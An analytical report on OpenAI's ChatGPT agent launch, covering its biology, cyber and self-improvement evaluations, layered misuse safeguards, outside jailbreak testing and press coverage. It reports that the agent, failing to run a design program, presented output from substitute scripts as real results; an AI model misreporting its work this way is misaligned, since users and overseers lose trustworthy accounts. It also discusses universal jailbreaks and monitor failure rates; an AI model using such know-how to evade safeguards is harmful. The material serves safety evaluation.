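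SecureBio also gave the agent three tasks that required tools. The agent wrote code for a routine DNA design problem and got a perfect score in nearly every run. It partly completed a computer exercise about obtaining a pathogen despite an existing control, and avoided an error that had commonly stopped earlier models. In the third task, it could not install or run a biological design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results from the program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

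The new tools seem to have contributed little to the success in the first task, since a helpful-only o3 also got a perfect score when SecureBio tested it through OpenAI's API in August. The failure in the third task soon became less typical of AI agents in general. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that agents in a later SecureBio benchmark used AI protein-design tools effectively, though they still applied their knowledge inconsistently across a long workflow.

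Two virologists with six and ten years of experience with highly dangerous viruses spent about ten hours trying to get harmful help from the agent. It was better than earlier models at giving accurate citations and links, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle a multi-part request covering background, experimental design and practical advice in one interaction. SecureBio thought this gave a clearer pathway to potential harm. In other exercises, the agent was more accurate than o3 at judging which harmful courses of action were most practical.

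These findings are less precise than test scores, but they concern an ability the question sets hardly measure, which is taking on a broad request and organising the work. A novice may not know which questions to ask or how the answers fit together, so an agent with this ability might help them more than its score on separate questions suggests.

### The seven experts

OpenAI also invited seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They gave it potentially dangerous tasks and filled in a survey about how well it did, how much it might help various kinds of user, and how it compared with other resources. Some tasks required only answers, while others required the agent to act, for example by operating biological design tools or downloading genetic data.

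The agent's answers were on average as good as those of a subject matter expert. It did worse on the agentic tasks, possibly because it gave incomplete responses and had technical faults. Overall, the experts rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI gave no separate figures for the two kinds of task.

The experts saw substantial potential for the agent to help users, particularly graduate students and researchers moving into biology from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. It might cut days of research to minutes. But they thought an inexperienced person, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgment. The agent sometimes gave wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were most concerned about resourceful, persistent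 novices.

The experts' findings neither establish nor rule out that the agent had reached OpenAI's High threshold. That threshold concerns novices, but the people who seemed likely to gain most were somewhat more advanced, and the experts gave specific reasons why the agent might fail a beginner. Still, a persistent novice may eventually notice a mistake and recover, especially with an agent that can keep searching for another answer.

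### What the model knew and what the tools added

The model family already had much of the biological ability before ChatGPT agent existed. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions within their own specialties. In SecureBio's August tests, o3 scored 58.3 percent on questions about human pathogens, compared with 30.8 percent for experts who answered individually selected questions. OpenAI had released o3 in April with a rating below High.

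The agent could add to this knowledge by finding specialised publications, combining information from them and giving links that a user could check. It scored 68.9 percent on BrowseComp, a harmless test of finding obscure information online, which also suggests that it was good at web research. Deep research had scored 51.5 percent and o3 about 50 percent, according to *GPT Agent is standing by*.

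Barak argued that the danger was real because models no longer merely provide information that a person could find by searching. That may be true of their ability to troubleshoot an experiment, but the agent's clearest improvement over o3 was in finding published information. This improvement can still count as uplift under OpenAI's definition, because a novice with a search engine might not have known that a particular paper existed, which search terms would find it or how to interpret it. The amount of uplift depends on how much the agent helped with those steps, and SecureBio's ten questions did not measure that because no novice took part.

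The tools for acting added less. The agent did worse when the seven experts asked it to act. It failed to run the design program and completed only part of the acquisition exercise. Some of the failures may have come from the restricted terminal, an unfinished product or the model, but OpenAI did not separate these causes. The main exception was the agent's ability to carry out a request with many parts, which requires the model to move between tools and keep working.

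SecureBio's published comparisons also leave out deep research. They compare the agent with o3, but deep research had been on sale since February and could already search and read many pages. If deep research had also answered four of the ten literature questions, the improvement over o3 would already have been present in a product that OpenAI had assessed as Medium under the old framework. If it had answered only one or two, the new combination of tools would look more important. The best experiment would have been to test the same model on the same questions, switching the browsers and terminal on and off in turn.

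### How much the small samples can support

Ten questions are too few to measure an ability precisely. A score of 4 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent on questions like SecureBio's. The comparison with o3 is somewhat more informative. If the agent were no better than o3 and had a 15 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right about one time in twenty.

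SecureBio selected the questions partly because o3 had done badly on them, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. If o3's true rate were 25 percent, an equally capable agent would have a better than one in five chance of getting at least four right. OpenAI reported ten runs for o3 but did not say that the agent had more than one. The result is suggestive, and the virologists' observations make it more credible, but it does not establish a large improvement by itself.

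The failure on all 15 hard virology questions is also limited evidence of inability, because an agent that could answer 18 percent of such questions correctly would still fail all 15 about one time in twenty.

OpenAI's larger tests have wider margins of error than readers may infer from its charts. The company based its confidence intervals on how much scores varied between repeated attempts at the same problems. As OpenAI acknowledged, this can understate the uncertainty for small datasets, because a different selection of problems might produce a different score. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so at a score of around 40 percent, the selection of questions alone creates a margin of about nine points in either direction. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this problem, but a lead of a few points would still be weak evidence.

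These samples are much too small to show that the agent had crossed the High threshold. They are better suited to OpenAI's actual decision, which required only serious doubt that the agent was below it. The agent's predecessor was close to the threshold, testers had found new abilities relevant to misuse, two of the outside tests had gone wrong, and OpenAI regarded all its results as lower bounds. More precise tests might have removed some of the doubt, but these could not. The High rating was therefore reasonable, and the results would have been a poor basis for declaring the agent below High.

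Larger question sets would not have settled how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk, which Mueller and Donoughe consider an open question. The threshold is also imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the definition could apply to a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The seven experts' concern about an unusually persistent novice might be enough to meet the threshold if 0.01 percent suffices, but their doubts about laboratory skill would be close to decisive against it if the model must enable every novice.

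A trial in which novices did harmless laboratory work with and without the agent would have provided better evidence. OpenAI reported no such study for this launch, though it did run a written trial with novices to test the safeguards.

### Cybersecurity stayed below High

OpenAI tested hacking ability in two ways. The first used more than 100 public capture-the-flag hacking challenges, the same kind it had given deep research and o3. They covered web applications, analysis of unfamiliar programs, attacks on running software, cryptography and miscellaneous problems, and ranged from high school to professional level. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and, as before, reported how often a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts.

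OpenAI had replaced easy and outdated challenges since April, and models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower on the new set. It therefore reran o3 and o4-mini and compared the models on runs without browsing, so that they could not look up the solutions. The agent did slightly better than the older models on college-level challenges and slightly worse on the high school and professional ones. OpenAI concluded that the difference in capability was minimal.

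The second test, the cyber range, used two simulated networks. One imitated a small online shop, with a web server, a server for building and releasing software, and cloud storage holding sensitive data. The model had to move between systems, exploit known kinds of weakness and obtain the data. The other network had only two machines and was designed to be easier. OpenAI gave the model the goal alone, the goal with a rough plan, or part of a working solution in code.

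No model completed either scenario with the goal alone or with the plan. With the partial solution, the agent, o3 and o4-mini completed both with high accuracy. OpenAI also tracked how far each model got. On the shop network, the agent identified the web server's username more often than the others, but OpenAI thought it had probably guessed it. In the easier scenario, the agent got slightly further than o3 without help, but not as far as o4-mini.

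In July, the agent failed the easier scenario in all 16 unaided attempts. OpenAI retested it in August with 30 attempts, and it succeeded once. An agent that succeeds one time in 30 will fail 16 times in a row more often than not, so the extra attempts alone may explain the success. In the August retest, the agent failed every unaided attempt at the other four scenarios, three of which were new.

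The correction gave little reason to change the tier. The agent rarely completed an exercise on two machines, so it was well short of automating a whole attack on a hardened target. Its hacking results also gave little sign that it could find and exploit useful vulnerabilities by itself. This evidence was much less ambiguous than the evidence in biology, although OpenAI still did not say what score would have led to a High rating. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that such omissions are common and that companies usually fail to explain why strong biological and cyber results indicate safety.

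The cyber finding applies only to models from that summer. In 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a later model.

### AI self-improvement stayed below High

To assess the risk of AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested the agent's engineering and research skills with 97 multiple-choice questions from OpenAI job interviews, 477 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and changes that employees had made to the company's code. In the last test, the agent had to reproduce a change from a written description, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked. OpenAI could learn little from the interview questions, because every model since o1 had scored similarly. It reported no improvement relevant to self-improvement risk.

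In PaperBench, the most demanding test, an agent has to reproduce recent AI research from scratch, which includes understanding a paper's contributions, writing the software and running the experiments. Graders divide each paper into many smaller tasks with clear criteria. OpenAI used 10 of the benchmark's 20 papers, choosing those that needed less than 10 gigabytes of outside data.

ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3 with or without browsing, even though the papers' original code was available online. Finding the right publication may be enough to answer one of SecureBio's literature questions, but to reproduce a research project, an agent still has to write a large program, run it and fix the errors. The agent's terminal did not give it a clear advantage there because o3 could also write and run code in OpenAI's tests.

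### Why the tools counted in biology

The thresholds measure different kinds of success. In biology, a model can reach High by helping a person who does the rest of the work, so better retrieval can contribute even if the agent never completes a task by itself. The cyber definition emphasises automation, so finding the first weakness in a network counts for little if the agent cannot complete the attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls that threshold vague and also highlights the word "automating". For self-improvement, the agent has to be useful as an engineer, and finding documents is only a small part of that job.

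OpenAI's o3 had already been close to the High threshold in biology, but not in hacking. A modest gain could therefore change the biology rating but not the hacking one, because the cumulative argument justifies concern about small improvements only when a model is already near the threshold.

Another, less satisfactory reason is that OpenAI let the agent browse in much of its biological testing but compared hacking skills without browsing. Both the agent and o3 had a terminal and attack software in the hacking tests, so the comparison showed whether the new model was better at hacking with similar tools, not what the browser added. OpenAI had good reason to stop models from looking up solutions to public challenges, but it could have tested browsing on private systems or measured tasks that need a browser, such as creating accounts or deceiving people by email. The cyber scores were low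 enough that such tests probably would not have changed the rating, but the scores cannot show that the browser made no difference.

OpenAI attributed the High rating to "the model's increased capabilities", so the tools were probably not the main cause, even in biology. It mentioned expanded tools separately, to explain why the product's overall risk was higher. Its main concerns there were hidden instructions on web pages and mistakes that could affect a customer.

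The next launch supports this interpretation. In August, OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, although it was a general model and SecureBio found it broadly similar to o3. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 remained on the cusp and that it was applying the rating mainly to ensure "organizational readiness" for later updates. It has since given the same rating to other new models, including GPT-5.5 and a model covered in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card. ChatGPT agent's retrieval tools gave OpenAI an additional reason to act in July, but GPT-5's reasoning model received the same rating a few weeks later without that combination of tools.

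## July 2025: what the High designation required before ChatGPT agent's launch

OpenAI had justified releasing Operator and deep research mainly by arguing that the models could not do enough harm. But once it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, its Safety Advisory Group had to find before launch that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI's case for a release depended on its safeguards.

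### The High standard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to protect any model rated High in biology with security controls, and to have safeguards against misuse working before anyone outside the company can use the model.

Security matters because a thief with a copy of the model could run it without OpenAI's filters. The required practices include strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI describes its security in one short paragraph of the agent's system card. The paragraph mentions access control, hardened infrastructure and limits on outgoing data but gives no test results. Outside analysts questioned whether the company had met its own standard.

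To meet the standard for misuse safeguards, OpenAI staff must support at least one of three claims for each plausible route to severe harm: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that OpenAI will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The standard has no fixed list of required safeguards. Staff also choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. OpenAI published many of the measurements for ChatGPT agent but few of the required scores.

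A month before the launch, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model rated High in biology should "bar users from gaining expert capabilities", and that meeting this condition might mean delaying a release, restricting who could use the model or turning off features.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

To design the safeguards, OpenAI worked with outside specialists to map how an attacker might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon. They marked the steps where an AI model could help and where failure would stop or greatly slow the attacker. The High threshold covers novices, not experts working with known threats, but OpenAI planned for both.

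OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, and this conclusion supports much of the safety case. A filter that sometimes fails can still protect against someone who needs many dangerous answers, if OpenAI notices the attempts and closes the account. The greatest danger is then a universal jailbreak, which would work on many questions.

OpenAI also divided biological content into three classes. The most dangerous is weapons help with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content is practical help with designing, growing or deploying a self-replicating organism. A vaccine researcher might also need such help. Low-risk content is general scientific explanation.

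### The layers of protection

For the first layer, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics. OpenAI accepted that a vaccine researcher asking about such a topic would get only a general answer.

Two automated systems then check the conversation. A fast classifier identifies content about biology and passes it to a reasoning model, which classifies it further and determines whether the user may see it. These checks run on all of the agent's traffic, covering the user's message, the agent's calls to external tools and its final answer in each turn.

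OpenAI was somewhat clearer than Anthropic had been about how its filters handled an agent's actions, because it mentioned "external tool calls". It did not say whether these included individual clicks and screenshots.

In the next layer, automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for people trying to create a weapon. OpenAI bans their accounts, tries to stop them from returning under other names, and may notify the police in extreme cases. The company tested this process on two days of traffic from attackers it had hired. All the active testers were flagged for urgent human review, and staff banned them. This shows that the process can handle obvious offenders, but a harder test would have hidden a few such accounts in ordinary traffic.

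Finally, OpenAI set up a team to fix weaknesses quickly after launch. The team collects reports from social media, the agent's own traffic and paid outside researchers, checks whether the reported attacks work, and then patches the filters or requests retraining of the model. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first researcher whose single prompt got the agent to answer ten forbidden questions from a fresh chat. Researchers had to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and wait until July 29, twelve days after the launch, to start testing. By July 2026, OpenAI (2026) had made its bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

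Much of this system already existed. OpenAI had been running early versions of it on o3, which it rated below High, and used the experience to improve its filters and human review. Anthropic had prepared for ASL-3 in a similar way. The High rating made OpenAI's voluntary measures a condition of release.

### What the scores measured

OpenAI tested the training and the two automated systems separately.

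| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Difficult prompts from testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 0.879 of responses safe; 0.779 for o4-mini |
| Training | Dangerous and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 of responses safe; 0.905 for o4-mini |
| Topic classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult examples labelled by biologists | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

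The safe-response scores measure how often training alone was enough to produce a safe response. On the experts' prompts, about 22 in 100 of o4-mini's responses were unsafe, compared with 12 in 100 of the agent's. OpenAI had not rated o4-mini High, so the comparison shows only that the agent behaved better than an existing product. Isolating the effect of the new training would require testing the same model before and after it.

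The topic classifier caught 96 percent of biology conversations. OpenAI had required at least 95 percent, one of the few required scores it published. The reasoning monitor caught about 84 percent of the dangerous examples in its test. OpenAI chose hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor should catch a larger share of typical dangerous requests.

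Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category. A precision of 0.647 means that about 35 of every 100 examples the monitor flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted these mistakes to catch more dangerous content. The share of false alarms could be much higher in real use, because when dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter will flag mostly harmless ones.

As a rough estimate, if training fails on 12.1 percent of hard prompts and the two systems together catch 80 percent of those failures (0.960 × 0.838), about 2.4 percent of hard prompts would still produce an unsafe answer. At that rate, someone who made thirty attempts would have an even chance of getting at least one. The true figure could be higher, because a request that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor, or lower, because most of the test material was unusually difficult.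 But a single unsafe answer would still leave someone far from having a weapon, and each blocked attempt gives OpenAI another reason to investigate the account.

In June, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI told Axios that "we basically need, like, near perfection". He added that people must quickly find and stop any harmful use that automated detection misses. None of the filters came close to perfection on the hard tests, so the safety case relied heavily on human reviewers. OpenAI published no error rates or response times for those reviewers.

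### Outside attempts to break the safeguards

Sixteen experts with biosafety-relevant PhDs tried to get harmful material from a pre-launch version of the agent with early versions of the filters. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 110 of which reported conversations the experts considered unsafe. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. The company either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many submissions fell into each group.

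FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still concluded that the agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

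The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was the most successful attacker. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before launch and planned to send the updated system back for more testing, so at launch it could not report that the institute had tried and failed to break the final version.

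OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) reports that UK AISI had by then produced more than a dozen detailed reports. The institute had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including accounts that OpenAI would not ban and access to the monitor's reasoning. According to OpenAI's summary, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

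These results are encouraging. They suggest that breaking the system was difficult and likely to attract attention, which makes the account bans more important. But OpenAI had turned the bans off for the institute, so this exercise could not show whether they would stop an attacker in time.

### The novice trial

OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, would help the kind of person described in the High threshold. It hired contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them at least a day to get used to the agent. Each contractor then took two one-hour quizzes, one on abrin, a plant toxin, and the other on anthrax, a bacterial disease. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers about making the toxin or bacterium effectively, and graders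 gave partial credit based on how specific and complete the answers were.

The estimates of effect size in this table are this report's own calculation from the means, margins and group sizes that OpenAI published.

| | Abrin quiz | Anthrax quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the agent | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) |
| Average with the agent | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |
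| Difference | +5.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Estimated effect size (*d*) | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| 95% interval for *d* | −0.17 to 0.69 | −0.48 to 0.41 |
| OpenAI's p-value | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Readers can work out the standard deviations from the published margins, because a 95 percent margin is about 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. For the 38 people who took the abrin quiz without the agent, this gives 4.3 ÷ 1.96 × √38, or about 13.5 points. The same calculation gives about 28 points for those who had the agent. Combining the two groups gives a standard deviation of about 22.7 points, and dividing the 5.8-point difference between the averages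 by that figure gives a *d* of 0.26.

OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6, which it called large, whereas most trials test whether there is any effect. The abrin result, with a p-value of 0.95, therefore gave no sign of an effect above 0.6, but the test did not directly address smaller effects. To pass this test, the agent would have had to raise the average abrin score by roughly 22 points.

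The trial provides some evidence against a large effect. If the true effect on the abrin quiz were exactly 0.6, a result as low as the one OpenAI observed would occur only about one time in twenty. The anthrax result would be rarer still. OpenAI's statement that the agent did not have a large effect is reasonable on this evidence, though barely so for abrin.

A moderate effect remains possible. A *d* of 0.5 on the abrin quiz would be a gain of about 11 points, well inside the interval. With groups of this size, an ordinary test for any difference would also miss a true effect of 0.3 about seven times in ten. The anthrax quiz gives less reason to suspect a benefit, but its interval still extends to 0.41.

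The group sizes suggest that the people who took the abrin quiz without the agent took the anthrax quiz with it, and vice versa. If so, each row of averages compares different people, and OpenAI did not say whether it had assigned them at random. If one group was better at the task, the results would overstate the agent's benefit on one quiz and understate it on the other. Averaging the two differences cancels this error if the agent helps equally on both quizzes, and gives a gain of about 2.5 points. OpenAI could have measured the gain more precisely by comparing each person's two scores, but it published only the group averages.

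Some people may also have gained much more than the average. Abrin scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it, perhaps because the agent helped some people and refused others, or because the groups differed to begin with. Large individual gains would matter because the experts who tested the agent's capabilities had worried most about unusually persistent novices.

OpenAI had faced a similar argument before. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that GPT-4 gave experts and students at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) recounts that critics objected to a statistical correction, without which the results would have been significant. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, added that a trial with 25 people in each group could not prove there was no effect. The 2025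 trial was better designed in one respect, because OpenAI decided in advance how large an effect it wanted to detect. But the effect it chose was large, and Marcus's point still applies to smaller ones.

### What the trial can say about the agent

The novices used a pre-deployment version of the product, so their scores reflect the model and its safeguards together. A small gain could mean that the safeguards blocked useful answers, or that the model added little to what a search engine provides. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by giving a third group the helpful-only version. Without that group, the trial provides little evidence about what the model could do without safeguards, and it does not conflict with the decision to treat the unguarded model as High.

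A quiz also measures something different from laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from the practical ability to carry out a plan, and states that the gap between describing a dangerous threat and making one is large, especially for people without relevant expertise.

Later studies had mixed results on whether language models help novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models clearly outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based biosecurity tasks, despite the models' safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025, in which 5.2 percent of those with language models completed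 a series of virology-related tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. Neither study tested OpenAI's safeguards, but together they suggest that a one-hour written quiz is a poor predictor of what a novice could achieve over several months.

### The finding and the remaining risks

The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It based this on an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that OpenAI withheld because they might help attackers. The framework gives no number for "sufficiently", so the group had to judge whether the remaining risks, of which OpenAI listed five, were acceptable.

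The most serious risk was that someone would find a new universal jailbreak after the launch. OpenAI accepted this risk because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, people looking for one might lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of public discoveries and fix them. The outside testing supports the first reason fairly well. The other two are less certain, since an attacker has no reason to publish a working method, and AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would stop people who can open several accounts.

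OpenAI also acknowledged that a user might collect dangerous knowledge gradually, by asking for slightly more detail each time or combining harmless answers from separate sessions. It considered this risk low because novices in its trial "were unable to gain significant uplift". This is the weakest of its reasons, because the trial did not rule out a moderate gain, and a one-hour session with a quiz cannot show what someone might piece together over the weeks or months that OpenAI expected an attack to take.

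Experts disagree about where to draw the line on dual-use biology, so OpenAI's policy might permit some dangerous content. OpenAI replied that the policy was cautious and more likely to block harmless questions. The testers' 25 reports of excessive refusals lend this some support.

Another risk was that a user might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in its on-screen actions, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought such glimpses were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm, but reported no test of this.

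The last risk came from a planned programme to give vetted biologists a less restricted version, which would answer detailed dual-use questions but still refuse to help with weapons. The programme's safety would depend partly on security at the customers' organisations. OpenAI considered the risk minimal because the conditions for access were strict, although it was still building the programme when it launched the agent.

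In August, the Safety Advisory Group made the same finding for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI reused the agent's threat model, classes of biological content and two-stage monitoring. Much of the work that the High designation had required for the agent therefore also applied to a general chat model.

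## How outside analysts read the ChatGPT agent decision

OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent system card on launch day, so outsiders could check the High rating against the evidence. They described the decision quite differently. A biosecurity specialist and a well-known AI commentator praised the company for acting before it had proof. Several news outlets reported that the agent could help people make biological weapons. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, thought the rating was probably right but that OpenAI had left out much of its reasoning.

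### Praise for acting before proof

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a senior technical consultant to the biosecurity programme of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended OpenAI's approach as a model for AI developers in industry and universities. She approved of OpenAI's decision to classify the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk", its detailed system card, the outside testing, and the biodefence summit it held in July.

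Teran's phrase slightly overstates how little OpenAI knew. The company lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but it had considerable evidence of risk, including its own experts' view that the agent could substantially help graduate students. Teran also wrote that OpenAI had concentrated on detecting long patterns of misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. OpenAI described the opposite priorities, saying its approach "focused on proactively preventing such content", with account bans as a further layer.

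Teran thought the real test would be how the protections worked in practice, and she left four questions open:

- How well would the system resist jailbreaks?
- How would the planned programme for trusted biologists balance research needs against security?
- How would OpenAI vet the people who applied to it?
- How quickly could the company detect and stop someone trying to misuse the agent?

The system card partly answers the first point, since it reports that OpenAI patched all seven universal attacks found by the UK AI Security Institute. On the trusted programme, OpenAI named some factors it would consider, such as an applicant's biosafety controls and intended use, but gave no standard that an applicant had to meet.

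OpenAI disclosed least about how quickly it responds to misuse and jailbreaks. Yet it had suggested ways to measure this in its Preparedness Framework, including response deadlines for human reviewers and the time needed to patch a known jailbreak. It also suggested counting how many accounts a tester could open undetected, which would have addressed Stein-Perlman's doubt that bans would work. OpenAI published none of these figures for the agent.

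Zvi Mowshowitz was at least as enthusiastic about the decision. In *GPT Agent is standing by*, he argued that a company should put safeguards in place once a model might need them, without waiting for proof that it does. He wrote that a sceptic could not plausibly dismiss OpenAI's decision as paranoia or marketing, as they might have dismissed Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May. But he found it hard to verify how effective or "real" OpenAI's work with outside experts was, and he doubted that the approach would be enough later on. One of his readers wondered whether the safeguards were "safety-washing" that would not stop anyone moderately determined.

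The evidence suggests that the safeguards were a serious attempt to prevent misuse. Outside testers found them harder to break than those of other models, and OpenAI accepted that its filters would sometimes block paying customers doing legitimate biology. None of the published tests settled whether the safeguards would stop a moderately determined attacker.

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* also gave OpenAI credit, but drew the gloomier lesson that the public was relying on the "good graces of AI companies". A week earlier, Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, strengthens this point. It reports that SecureBio found Grok 4 scored 51.4 percent on questions about human pathogens, compared with 58.3 percent for o3, and slightly beat o3 on molecular biology. Someone blocked by OpenAI's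 filters could therefore have tried a rival model with similar knowledge.

OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke this clause for ChatGPT agent. But as long as precaution is voluntary, the example that Teran praised protects the public only to the extent that other companies follow it.

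### How a precaution became an ability

In the headline of Nolan's article, Fortune said that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". Nolan explained in her second paragraph that a High classification means a model can give novices meaningful assistance and enable them to create known threats. This fairly paraphrases OpenAI's definition of High, but it was an error to apply it to a product that OpenAI had decided only to *treat* as High. Nolan reported the company's doubts and its phrase "precautionary approach" further down, so the article as a whole is more accurate than its headline.

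Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is much shorter and leaves out the doubts. It reported that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI used those words in a sentence saying it did *not* have definitive evidence that the model could do this. Semafor's "potentially" keeps some uncertainty, but its readers could not tell that OpenAI had looked for proof and failed to find it.

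Semafor also gave "designing a virus" as an example of the harm. Help with new threats falls under the Critical tier, not High, and the experts from Signature Science had found no significant uplift for new threats.

Transformer, which Semafor cited, opened with the same fragment of OpenAI's sentence but quoted the rest a few paragraphs later and described the test results as mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* announced that the agent "poses 'high' biological and chemical risk", before explaining that OpenAI was treating it that way. The newsletter's wording confuses capability with risk. OpenAI rates what a model could do without safeguards, so even a proven High rating would not have meant that the product posed a high risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk from the product on sale.

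OpenAI's staff made the confusion more likely. Boaz Barak and Keren Gu both wrote that this was the first model the company had "classified" as High, which sounds more like a finding than "decided to treat" does. Barak added that "the risk is very real". Both said plainly that OpenAI could not be sure, but their statements also gave journalists several short warnings to quote.

In their posts, OpenAI staff mainly responded to people who thought the danger was imaginary. Barak wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive protections. Stein-Perlman already accepted that and asked about what OpenAI had left unexplained.

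### Whether o3 was already over the line

Stein-Perlman agreed that the agent might meaningfully help novices, but he thought the same might be true of o3. He complained that OpenAI had never explained why o3, which outperformed most expert virologists, would not provide meaningful uplift. He also could not tell from the agent's system card how OpenAI translated test scores into risk or what result would have worried the company.

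OpenAI rated o3 below High in April, and in June BGR quoted the company saying the model remained "below the High capability threshold". In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, an incremental improvement on o3, as High.

The published scores do not explain the change. On the tacit knowledge questions, for example, o3 and the agent fell in the same range relative to the experts, yet OpenAI rated o3 below High and the agent High. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as the outside testers' observations, but no reader could have predicted either rating from the scores. This supports Stein-Perlman's earlier criticism of the industry in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

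OpenAI went a little further in August with GPT-5, introducing TroubleshootingBench, a test built from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists with PhDs had used themselves. The scientists changed any procedure they had taken from a publication so that a model could not look it up. For each procedure, they wrote three questions describing a mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its indicative threshold.

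Publishing that number was an improvement because it showed readers what kind of score OpenAI regarded as significant. But the company did not explain why matching a good expert at troubleshooting should mark the point where a model can help a novice make a weapon. A model that passes the test might be unable to help a beginner who cannot describe what went wrong, and one that fails might still help with other steps.

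### Security

Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI probably believed it had met the High standard for security, but he found the system card ambiguous and its paragraph on security without substance.

He was right that OpenAI never stated it had met the standard. Its wording indirectly suggests that it had, because it wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" and placed the security paragraph in the part of the card about safeguards for High biological risk. But the paragraph covers only some of the practices the framework requires. OpenAI mentioned access control, monitoring and a programme against insider threats, but not independent audits, checks on outside software suppliers, or approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. It may have had all of these, but readers had no way to know.

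A direct claim would also have been hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that nobody can judge a level of security from a list of general principles. It asks companies to name the attackers they expect to withstand or to report what happened when skilled testers tried to break in. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard at least names a type of attacker. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that some companies that now rely on safeguards were not even claiming to be secure against hacker groups.

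This gap matters more than the filters' occasional errors if the worry is that an attacker could steal the model. Stein-Perlman considered stolen models and misalignment more dangerous than misuse by ordinary customers, which he thought companies could solve fairly easily.

### Misalignment

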